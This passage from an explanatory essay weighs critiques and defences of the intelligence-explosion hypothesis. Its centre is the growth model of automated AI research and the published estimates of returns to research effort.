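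Ord also gives an example that suggests a way around the problem. Suppose AI sped up progress tenfold, so that a decade of ordinary progress took one year. Whether this happened wouldn't depend on the units we use for intelligence, because the claim compares two lengths of time. It is very close to what most people now mean by an intelligence explosion, and Thorstad's fifth reason doesn't count against it.

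If intelligence has no natural scale, defenders have a problem too, because "a thousand times more intelligent" has no clear meaning. Thorstad is right to ask anyone who uses such phrases to define the quantity and explain what a machine with that much of it could do. But he doesn't think vagueness about intelligence is enough to refute the defenders. On Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* in October 2025, he agreed with Chalmers that one could replace "intelligence" with performance on a hundred different tests and make the same argument.

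### What has changed since Thorstad's paper

Thorstad's paper came out in May 2024, but he says he wrote it around 2020 or 2021, and some of his remarks about AI are now out of date.

Thorstad invited defenders to name a plausible measure of performance that showed consistent exponential growth, and said that nobody had done so. A measure that meets his challenge now exists. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a system can complete, judged by how long the task takes a human expert. Ord says this time horizon has grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster. It is a limited measure of intelligence because it covers routine professional work on a computer, and a system could do all of that perfectly and still be poor at learning on the job or at original thinking.

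Thorstad also wrote that many experts expected hardware growth to slow down. The show notes to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, which means it more than triples every year. Thorstad was writing about Moore's law, whereas total capacity also grows when companies buy more chips. So he may still be right about chips, but growth in the computing power available for AI has not slowed down.

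Thorstad's concession that machines might approach human intelligence is also smaller now than it was. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI systems can often complete very large software projects when the results are easy to check. It also revises an earlier forecast that progress in 2026 would be slightly slower than in 2025, and now predicts that it will be a good deal faster.

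None of this shows that growth will continue through ten more doublings, the claim Thorstad mainly disputes. He also accepts that other researchers have since built models in which an intelligence explosion occurs, though he says he has more often encountered other kinds of reply.

### Smarter than people, but no Singularity

Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, predicts that machines will surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but he doubts that runaway growth will follow. People might have to program much of that superhuman intelligence themselves, slowly and painfully.

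Walsh gives six arguments, of which diminishing returns is the most familiar. He also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who grew up expecting domed cities and jet-packs, and who says that being able to visualise a future "is not evidence that it is likely or even possible". Another of Walsh's arguments, adapted from Vinge, is that a dog that thinks faster still can't play chess, so faster chips alone won't produce intelligence. This is a good answer to anyone who relies only on Moore's law, but a poor one once a machine can already do useful research, because a researcher who thinks a hundred times faster could do much more research.

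Walsh also sees no reason why growth should take off at the level of human intelligence. Copernicus and Darwin taught us that we are less special than we thought, and he says it is circular to assume that we are clever enough to build the machine that starts the explosion. But the human level matters in practice because people currently do most of the work of improving AI. A machine that matched them at that job could add enormously to the workforce. This makes the human level a natural place for progress to speed up, though the speed-up may not be large or last.

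He thinks one of his strongest arguments is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving how you learn. People can get better at chess much more easily than at learning in general. He wrote that neural networks had become very good at recognising speech, but that this had not improved the learning algorithms, which people still had to design.

That was accurate when Walsh wrote it, but AI systems now do some of this work. Ord's examples include designing a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helping to write the code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. So improving the learner is now one of the tasks that AI systems learn to do. Walsh's distinction still matters because a system could be excellent at writing code but much worse at finding a better learning algorithm.

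His other two arguments are about limits. Intelligence may have a ceiling, and there is no reason to assume that the ceiling is far above us. For some problems, the work required also grows faster than any computer's speed can. Suppose a computer has just enough time to find a salesman's shortest route through 20 cities by checking every possible route. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only 22 cities. But Walsh admits that this is about the worst case, and that AI often relies on shortcuts. The limit on brute force can be far below the limit on intelligence. By 2006, mathematicians using cleverer methods had found the shortest route through 85,900 points.

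Walsh's position is close to that of some defenders. *Rebooting the singularity*, a philosophical reply to recent critics, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. Thorstad dismisses weak versions as "an entirely different claim". He describes them as no more than the claim that AI will improve until it reaches roughly the human level, with no acceleration and no machines orders of magnitude beyond us.

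He is right about that, and people who retreat to the weak claim shouldn't keep using arguments for the strong one. But on his description, Walsh's forecast would more than satisfy the weak claim. So a sceptic and a defender could expect much the same machines and disagree mainly about whether to call their arrival a Singularity.

### A trilemma about the word

In 2023 a further objection appeared, which takes the form of a trilemma about what "singularity" means:

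- If the word is literal, it refers to a point where a formula gives infinity. Such points are mathematical artefacts that probably never occur in nature.
- If it is a metaphor for dramatic technological change, the data can't settle whether the change is coming, because an S-curve fits them as well as an exponential does.
- If it is neither, it is meaningless, and people should stop using it.

Water going down a drain illustrates the literal meaning. In a simple formula, the water's speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the centre, so the speed at the centre is infinite. Real water never reaches infinite speed, but it does speed up as it approaches the centre, and the formula describes that correctly over most of the distance. Similarly, a growth model that gives infinity in some future year can be right about the ten years before it, even if it is wrong about that year.

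The point about metaphor is stronger, and it counts against anyone who relies on a curve alone. Modis, for example, could fit both shapes to data similar to Kurzweil's milestones. But researchers can also study the causes of growth, for instance by measuring how much more work each improvement takes. Even if growth follows an S-curve, that doesn't show where it levels off, and a plateau a thousand times above the starting point would still allow an explosion.

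The charge that "Singularity" is meaningless fails once someone gives the word a testable definition. "AI will cause a decade of ordinary progress within a year" is one, and Vinge listed signs that would show he was wrong. The trilemma is a good reason to ask what people mean by the word, but it doesn't show that every definition is bad.

### Possibility, likelihood and preparation

The most direct reply to the sceptics is that general intelligence already exists. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so matter can be arranged to think using very little energy. An existing example is better evidence than merely showing that such an arrangement would not contradict physics.

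However, brains are evidence of a level of intelligence and not of a rate of growth. No brain has ever redesigned itself and then used the result to do it again. Birds had shown for millions of years that flight was possible, but nobody could have learned from them that an aircraft would break the sound barrier 44 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. (It did, of course, so the lack of a natural example was no evidence against it either.)

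Another reply is that something can be worth preparing for even if it is unlikely. People insure their houses although they don't expect a fire. If an intelligence explosion had a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, it would be worth spending up to $100 billion to remove that risk. So "then we must prepare" can follow from a mere possibility, and Nordmann's criticism is too strong on this point.

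The insurance argument still needs a probability, and showing that something is possible doesn't supply one. If the probability can be as small as we like, the argument proves too much, because a large enough imagined disaster would outweigh every ordinary concern. Thorstad discusses this problem in the Into AI Safety interview and admits that it is hard to find a theory of rational choice that avoids it. Preparation also takes resources from other causes. Thorstad objects that philanthropists have moved money to AI safety from charities that can save a life for about $5,000, and Nordmann considers ethical attention scarce too. To judge whether the money is well spent, we need to know whether the chance is nearer to one in ten or one in a million. Even a good case for the spending wouldn't make the explosion any more likely.

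Sceptics can make the opposite mistake of treating an unproven claim as false. Nordmann calls the story of the Singularity "wrong" in the subtitle of a 2008 article, but the article shows at most that extrapolation is a bad argument for it. In the abstract of a 2022 working paper, Thorstad called the hypothesis's growth assumptions "implausible". The abstract of the published version calls them "undersupported", which is easier to defend. Yet in the published paper Thorstad also writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". The weakness of Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments can't establish that the hypothesis is false unless it was very improbable to begin with, and that depends on which earlier cases of growth we compare it with.

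A lack of evidence counts against a claim mainly when people have looked where the evidence should have been. When Thorstad was writing in 2020 or 2021, AI systems could do very little AI research, so nobody could have observed whether such work speeds up progress. The lack of evidence was then a reason to withhold belief in an intelligence explosion, but hardly a reason to expect that one would never happen.

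## The strongest current defence: a model of automated AI research

Thorstad asked for evidence about growth, and supporters of the most developed defence try to supply it. They focus on the research that improves AI software and say much less about intelligence in general. People already do this research, so economists can count the researchers and measure what they achieve. They can then ask whether progress would speed up or slow down if AI systems took it over.

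This claim is much narrower than Good's, and it avoids most of the difficulty of defining a scale of intelligence. It is fairly clear what it means for a program to do the same job with half the computing power, whereas nobody can say what would make one machine twice as intelligent as another.

### From intelligence to research labour

In this debate, "software" means everything about an AI system except the chips. One measure of its quality is how much computing power developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

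The model comes from economics, where Charles Jones published it in 1995. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant during the 20th century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Ideas get harder to find, so sustaining the same growth rate takes more and more researchers. In 2017 Philippe Aghion and his co-authors worked out the conditions under which automation could still make growth accelerate, and in 2023 Tom Davidson built an early model of this kind for AI.

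Cunningham and colleagues don't accept Good's "unquestionably", even for fully automated research. They note that people use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently, sometimes so broadly that it could cover almost any technology, so they focus on self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can make AI progress accelerate without more human researchers or chips.

### Papers and doublings

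Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this approach to AI software in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They begin with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

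The table shows two cases. In the first, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, and in the second it needs one and a half times as many.

| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed (tripling) | Time taken | Papers needed (rising by half) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
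| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 months | 6.75 | 0.8 months |

Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows down in one and speeds up in the other, where the formula reaches infinity after eight months. The workforce doubles with each improvement, so progress speeds up if the work required for the next one less than doubles. A sceptic therefore has to show that the work required at least doubles each time, not just that ideas are getting harder to find.

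Eth and Davidson summarise this balance in one number, the returns to research effort, $r$. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With $r$ = 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With $r$ = 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the formula reaches infinity after about 81 days. Even with $r$ = 0.7, software would become about 30 times better in ten months, so a value below 1 isn't necessarily reassuring, but it would rule out a self-sustaining software intelligence explosion.

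### The growth equation

The full model needs two quantities that change over time. $A$ is the quality of the software, and $E$ is the amount of research labour, counted as the equivalent number of human researchers. With suitable units, software improves at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ determines how much progress increases when more researchers work at the same time. If $\lambda$ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If $\lambda$ = 0.5, they make only 41 percent more, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.

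The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by $A$, which gives the percentage growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1, software that is twice as good needs twice as many researchers to keep improving at the same percentage rate. If $\beta$ is zero, percentage gains never get harder. Bostrom's worked example, in which recalcitrance falls as $1/I$, effectively assumes this.

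While people do the research, $E$ depends on hiring. For software to improve at a steady percentage rate, $E^{\lambda}$ has to grow as fast as $A^{\beta}$. This means that $\lambda$ times the growth rate of research labour equals $\beta$ times the growth rate of software, so

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of software}}{\text{growth rate of research labour}}$$

For example, if the number of researchers doubles every year and software doubles every eight months, $r$ is 1.5. Economists can therefore estimate $r$ from the history of human research, before any AI system takes over the work.

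Full automation changes what determines $E$. Suppose a company's chips can run a million AI researchers. If better software halves the computing power that each one needs, the same chips can run two million. So $E$ is proportional to $A$, or $E = kA$, where $k$ depends on the fixed stock of chips. Substituting this into the equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

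Doubling $A$ now multiplies the research effort by $2^{\lambda}$ and the difficulty of the next step by $2^{\beta}$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ (equivalently, if $r > 1$), effort rises faster than difficulty and the percentage growth rate keeps rising. If the two exponents are equal, growth is exponential, and if $\beta$ is greater, the rate falls.

Good's fourth step lacked this condition. The model gives a mechanism and a rate, but its conclusion depends on an inequality that could be false. It doesn't give a date, because it measures time from the point when AI systems can do all the research.

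### The case made by Chan and colleagues

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is the most prominent statement of the argument. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes it hard to dismiss the idea as a fringe belief. But the paper isn't independent confirmation of the 2025 report, since Eth and Davidson are also among its authors, and several of the others work for companies that are trying to automate AI research.

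As AI systems get better and faster at research, they add to the effective workforce, which then produces better AI systems that expand it again. Other technologies have similar loops. For example, better chips run better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think AI may be different because it could take over a growing share of the work, until each improvement speeds up nearly the whole process.

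Their estimate of the workforce is a short calculation. Language models produce text in small units called tokens, and OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ of them a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{10^{13}}{5 \times 10^{5}} = 2 \times 10^{7}$$

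or 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten in either direction, so the range runs from 2 million to 200 million. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper, puts the number of people now working on frontier AI research in the thousands.

The calculation assumes that all of OpenAI's capacity goes to research and that expert-level systems will need about as much computation to run as today's. The second assumption could be badly wrong. Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that the first such systems will need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect efficiency gains to reduce the computation needed fairly soon, so this would probably delay the enormous workforce rather than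 prevent it.

Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could hold the loop back:

- **Diminishing returns.** Researchers use up the easy ideas, and extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. The authors think the limited evidence suggests that this wouldn't prevent an explosion.
- **Computing power and data.** Experiments need chips, and training needs data. The authors call the evidence on computing power mixed, and say that the data problem varies a great deal between fields.
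- **Hard-to-automate tasks.** A few remaining human tasks could hold up everything else, though indirect evidence suggests that sufficiently fast automation could overcome this.
- **Slow processes.** A training run can take three months or more, and there is no direct evidence on how much this would limit progress.

They conclude only that there is a "coherent pathway" to a software intelligence explosion, consistent with the existing evidence. They also accept that the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed to start one.

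This position is stronger than the claim that an explosion is physically possible, because the pathway has identifiable steps and quantities that researchers can measure. But it doesn't show that an explosion is likely. The evidence is also consistent with a fizzle, as two of the three published ranges for $r$ that the paper cites include values below 1. The paper calls on governments to prepare because the stakes are high, which doesn't require an explosion to be the most probable outcome.

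Retellings can easily omit this caution. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, first reports the authors as saying that self-improving models "will create" an intelligence explosion, but later says, accurately, that they consider one far from certain.

### How fast would progress accelerate?

To see how fast progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues take their exponents from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, who found suggestive but highly uncertain evidence that returns are high enough. Averaging the central estimates for three areas of AI research gives $\lambda$ = 1.40 and $\beta$ = 1.01, so $r$ is about 1.39. Software currently takes about 4.5 months to double in training efficiency, and the example uses this for the first doubling after full automation. The rest is arithmetic:

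1. The difference between the exponents is 1.40 − 1.01 = 0.39.
2. Each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long.
3. The first four doublings take about 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months.
4. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes $\log_2(10)/0.39$, or about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine gives

$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^9}{1-0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

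At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If the series continued forever, it would sum to $4.5/(1-0.76)$, or about 19 months, which is when the model reaches infinity.

The value of $\lambda$ in this example is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. As Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the standard theory puts $\lambda$ at 1 or less, because people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. Chan and colleagues list this duplication among their frictions, but their example assumes the opposite.

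Lowering $\lambda$ while keeping $r$ the same slows the acceleration but does not stop it, because the speed depends on the difference between the exponents, not their ratio. The first doubling takes 4.5 months in every row of the table.

| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | $r$ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Progress ten times faster | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76 percent as long | 17 months | 19 months |
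| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82 percent as long | 23 months | 26 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 91 percent as long | 44 months | 49 months |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | The same | Never | Never |
| 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 19 percent longer | Never | Never |

With $\lambda$ at 1, the tenfold acceleration comes about six months later, which hardly matters to the argument. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, it takes more than three and a half years. So $r$ determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed also depends on $\lambda$.

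Most of the predicted progress also comes at the end. In the original example, the first year would bring as much progress as about 17 months at a steady 4.5 months per doubling. Even 17 months in, the total would be only a little over three years' worth at that steady rate. All further progress would have to come in the last two months, where the model is least reliable.

The model matters even if it is wrong about those two months. Software would be about 370 times better when progress became ten times faster, or about 3,700 times better if $\lambda$ is 1. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Forethought guesses that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before reaching physical limits. About a hundred-thousandfold of that gain would only reduce the computation needed to train top human-level AI to the amount a person needs to learn. These figures are very rough,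 but a limit a million times lower would still leave room for the tenfold acceleration.

The example also leaves out the sudden increase in the workforce that full automation might bring. Taken literally, the equation gives absurd results here. If the workforce grew from thousands to millions and $\lambda$ were 1, progress would become a thousand times faster overnight. Eth and Davidson roughly estimate that the doubling time would instead fall from about six months to one or two, a three- to sixfold acceleration. A thousandfold increase in labour would produce that acceleration only if $\lambda$ were between about 0.16 and 0.26.

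There may be a good explanation for this gap. The number of chips available for experiments wouldn't grow with the workforce, and a sudden increase in researchers would probably waste more effort than gradual growth. But the gap still means the equation can't be applied unchanged to the very large increases in labour that would make up an explosion. Chan and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Economists have tested models of this kind against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates an intelligence explosion could produce.

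### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that $\lambda$ and $\beta$ stay fixed while software improves enormously. Eth and Davidson expect $r$ to fall eventually, reaching zero at the physical limit, where more research would bring no further progress. Like Chalmers and Yudkowsky, they doubt that the limit is just above the human level. But if $r$ starts at 1.2, a modest decline would end the acceleration.

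The vertical line at 19 months also depends partly on the form of the equation. Ord shows that slightly weaker feedback, with $A$ growing at a rate proportional to $A \log A$, would make growth faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Defenders don't need a literal infinity, so this is a problem only for those who predict a date for one.

A bigger assumption is that efficiency can stand in for intelligence. If software improves only by needing less computing power to run, $E$ is proportional to $A$ almost by definition, since the same chips can run more copies, but each copy is no more intelligent than before. Ord therefore calls this an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion, and says that nobody using this approach has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence itself. He also regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could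 work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was the better option.

If the gains instead come from training more capable systems, $E$ is proportional to $A$ only if effective labour rises in proportion to capability. Chan and colleagues call this assumption "potentially questionable", and it could be too generous or too cautious. A huge number of mediocre researchers might never match one genius, in which case making the systems more capable would add more effective labour than the model implies.

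Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that if research labour could simply be added up, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and builds a model that separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

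Tadepalli's model also drops the assumption of full automation. The share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. An explosion then requires AI both to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do and to keep taking over new ones, and both have to happen fast enough. People would become the bottleneck if AI only became more efficient. If it only took over new tasks, the fixed stock of chips would have to cover more and more work, with no growth in the number of automated researchers.

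This makes the case for an explosion more realistic, because it no longer depends on AI doing everything, but also more demanding, because meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. When Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence, both conditions held in 49 percent of them. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from the past. The largest source of uncertainty was how quickly AI software is becoming more efficient.

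## Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Nobody in this debate denies that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, but people disagree about how quickly. After full automation, progress speeds up only if better software adds researchers faster than the remaining problems get harder. A sceptic who could show that $r$ is well below 1 would therefore have a very strong case against a self-sustaining software intelligence explosion.

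The best-known evidence comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They estimated how many researchers were working on a technology by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. They then defined

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{percentage growth rate of the technology}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

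Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the research effort behind that growth rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its starting level, a decline of almost 7 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues also found declines in farming and medicine, and a roughly 41-fold decline across the whole US economy since the 1930s.

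### Eighteen times the effort

How much an 18-fold rise in effort counts against an intelligence explosion depends on what the effort produced. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so each doubling raised the number of researchers needed to keep up the pace by only about 14 percent.

If a chip with twice as many transistors could have supplied twice as many chip researchers, the workforce would have doubled with each doubling of transistors while the difficulty grew by 14 percent, and progress would have accelerated sharply. Transistor counts grew about five times as fast as research effort, so $r$ was about 5. There was no explosion because transistors couldn't do the research, so companies had to hire people.

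The same study's results for the US economy as a whole are much more discouraging. Each 1 percent gain in productivity made further growth about 3 percent harder to get, which puts $r$ near a third. Research got harder in both cases, but $r$ was about 15 times as high for chips. Neither figure necessarily applies to AI software.

Improvements can also arrive faster even as each one takes more work. Sunehag (2026) points out in *From Grind to Grasp* that total machine computation per improvement can rise while human effort per improvement falls. If human effort was limiting the pace, progress then speeds up in calendar time.

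### A refutation that doesn't work

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from rising costs. It argues that if an intelligence explosion were under way, each improvement should take less human and computational effort than the last. But annual research spending on AI rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The paper treats these trends as part of the evidence "fundamentally refuting" the mechanism that Good and Bostrom described.

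The exam can't support this conclusion because scores can't exceed 100 percent. A rise from 44 to 60 percent removes 29 percent of a system's errors, and a rise from 88 to 91.6 percent removes 30 percent, although the second gain is only 3.6 points. The shrinking gains are roughly what one would expect from steady progress towards a perfect score.

A measure without a ceiling gives a very different result. By one common estimate, the computing power needed to train a model of fixed ability falls by two-thirds each year. From 2020 to 2025, that is a 243-fold improvement, or almost eight doublings, while El Louadi's spending figures doubled a little over twice. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives returns of about 3.5. This calculation is far too crude to estimate $r$, since much of the money bought chips and some of the efficiency gains may have depended on them. Still,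 his spending figures are compatible with returns well above 1.

The larger mistake is in the prediction itself, because an intelligence explosion doesn't require each improvement to take less effort. In the toy model of papers and doublings, each doubling needed one and a half times as many papers as the last, but the doublings still came faster and faster because the workforce doubled each time. El Louadi makes a stronger point when he says that, by November 2025, no system had shown it could keep improving itself indefinitely without people. That is a good reason to think an explosion hadn't started, but the rising effort behind each improvement doesn't show that an explosion is impossible.

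### Estimating returns from published papers

The relevant value is therefore $r$ for AI software. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill tried to estimate it in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards) and language models, three fields where researchers had already estimated how quickly software was improving.

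Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field each year, using the OpenAlex database. Counting papers has an advantage over counting researchers, because more productive researchers publish more papers. They then used a statistical method that starts with a broad range of possible values for $\lambda$ and $\beta$ and narrows it to those that fit the data.

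The central estimates of $r$ run from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the estimate is 1.89, with a 90 percent interval of 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision, it is 1.26, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. The widest interval, for reinforcement learning, runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Taken at face value, these estimates moderately support the defenders' case, since all the central ones are above 1. But progress would fizzle at the bottom of the intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning, and accelerate very quickly at the top of all three.

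These intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they assumed that the rate was constant. Steady growth determines the ratio of the two exponents but not their individual values. For example, $\lambda$ = 1.40 and $\beta$ = 1.01 give an $r$ of 1.39, as do $\lambda$ = 0.70 and $\beta$ = 0.505.

This helps explain why $\lambda$ averages 1.40, even though duplicated work should keep it at or below 1. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the data can't determine the individual exponents, and they hope the ratio is more reliable. That hope is reasonable, but forecasting how fast progress would accelerate requires the individual exponents.

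Counting papers also misses research done elsewhere. Language models use "residual connections", shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers, and this idea drew heavily on work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a broader count, including academic work, would show effort growing more slowly than a count confined to AI companies. The same progress would then have taken less additional effort, and $r$ would be higher.

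Growing computing power probably biases the estimates the other way. Researchers have had access to more and more chips, and each increase in scale may have made new easy improvements possible. If the number of chips were fixed, this would stop. Davidson compares two estimates of progress in image recognition. OpenAI measured the computing power needed to reach one fixed level of ability and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI's estimate was nine months. Replacing nine months with 16 would cut an estimate of $r$ by 44 percent. A cut of that size would lower the central figure for computer vision from 1.26 to about 0.7.

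Most estimates of software progress also measure the compute needed to train a model, whereas the loop depends on the compute needed to run one, since that determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. More efficient training can still help, because developers can use the compute they save to train a better model, but this argument again relies on the questionable assumption that effective labour rises in proportion to capability.

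### Which growth rates go into the ratio

To see how much these choices matter, one can put different published figures into the formula for $r$, which is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Most of the efficiency estimates in the table come from a list compiled by Cunningham and colleagues. Tadepalli derives the figure for running a model from the falling prices of freely downloadable models at a fixed score on a science exam, after removing the effect of better hardware.

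The two right-hand columns use different measures of research input. One uses staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The other follows Cunningham and colleagues, who also count the chips used for experiments and assume that total inputs triple each year.

| What became more efficient | Improvement per year | $r$, counting staff only | $r$, if inputs triple each year |
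|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Initial training, overall estimate | 3-fold | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Running a model at a fixed test score | 3.2-fold | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| The entire software stack, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| The entire software stack, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.1 |

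The estimate of $r$ changes by about a quarter with the measure of inputs used, but almost sixfold with the measure of efficiency. The gap between small and large models is an especially serious problem for defenders, because it suggests that some of the gains appeared only because companies kept building larger systems.

Better data won't necessarily support the defenders' case either. Computer chess has some of the best records of software progress, because programs have played one another and received ratings for decades. In a 2024 study, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho estimated an $r$ of 0.83 for chess, which is below 1, though the margin of error runs from about 0.5 to 1.1. This is weak evidence about language models, because chess is a single narrow game and people did the research on it.

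### Is the loop strong enough today?

The value of $r$ describes what happens once AI does all the research, when doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of researchers. People still do much of the work, so doubling efficiency now would less than double the total research effort, and an $r$ above 1 would not mean that an explosion had begun.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much less. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

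$$r \times \left(\begin{array}{c}\text{gain in research effort}\\ \text{from better AI}\end{array}\right) \times \left(\begin{array}{c}\text{gain in AI ability}\\ \text{from better software}\end{array}\right) > 1$$

They set $r$ at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. Past models suggest that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. An acceleration can be sustained only if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 percent.

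The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9 percent per point when spread over the 16 points. At that rate, doubling software efficiency adds nearly 50 percent to research effort, but the loop requires 100 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the shortfall is probably larger.

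In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of other technologies. But he calculates that this loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In the terms used above, doubling software efficiency would add only about 7 to 15 percent to research effort.

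Naam's chart of the loop's strength cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but shows a much larger shortfall than their figures, which put the loop less than a factor of two short. The input most likely to explain the difference is AI's effect on research productivity, which has the least evidence. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Using those numbers instead of Anthropic's fourfold gain, with the rest of the calculation unchanged, makes the loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak, which covers much of Naam's range. Reproducing his figures exactly would require a productivity gain of only 1.3 to 1.6 times.

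Disagreement about $r$ could easily matter as much. If $r$ is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 8 percent per point. The estimated 9 percent would then be just enough. If $r$ is 0.5, the threshold rises to about 31 percent. (Combining figures in this way is only a check on how fragile the result is, because the two teams measure research effort differently.)

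Both calculations also average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the entire fourfold gain came in the last eight of those 16 points, the recent gain per point would be twice the average and above the 15 percent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

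One recent change, however, suggests a lower $r$. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year but software efficiency is not, $r$ is below the value of 1 Cunningham and colleagues assume.

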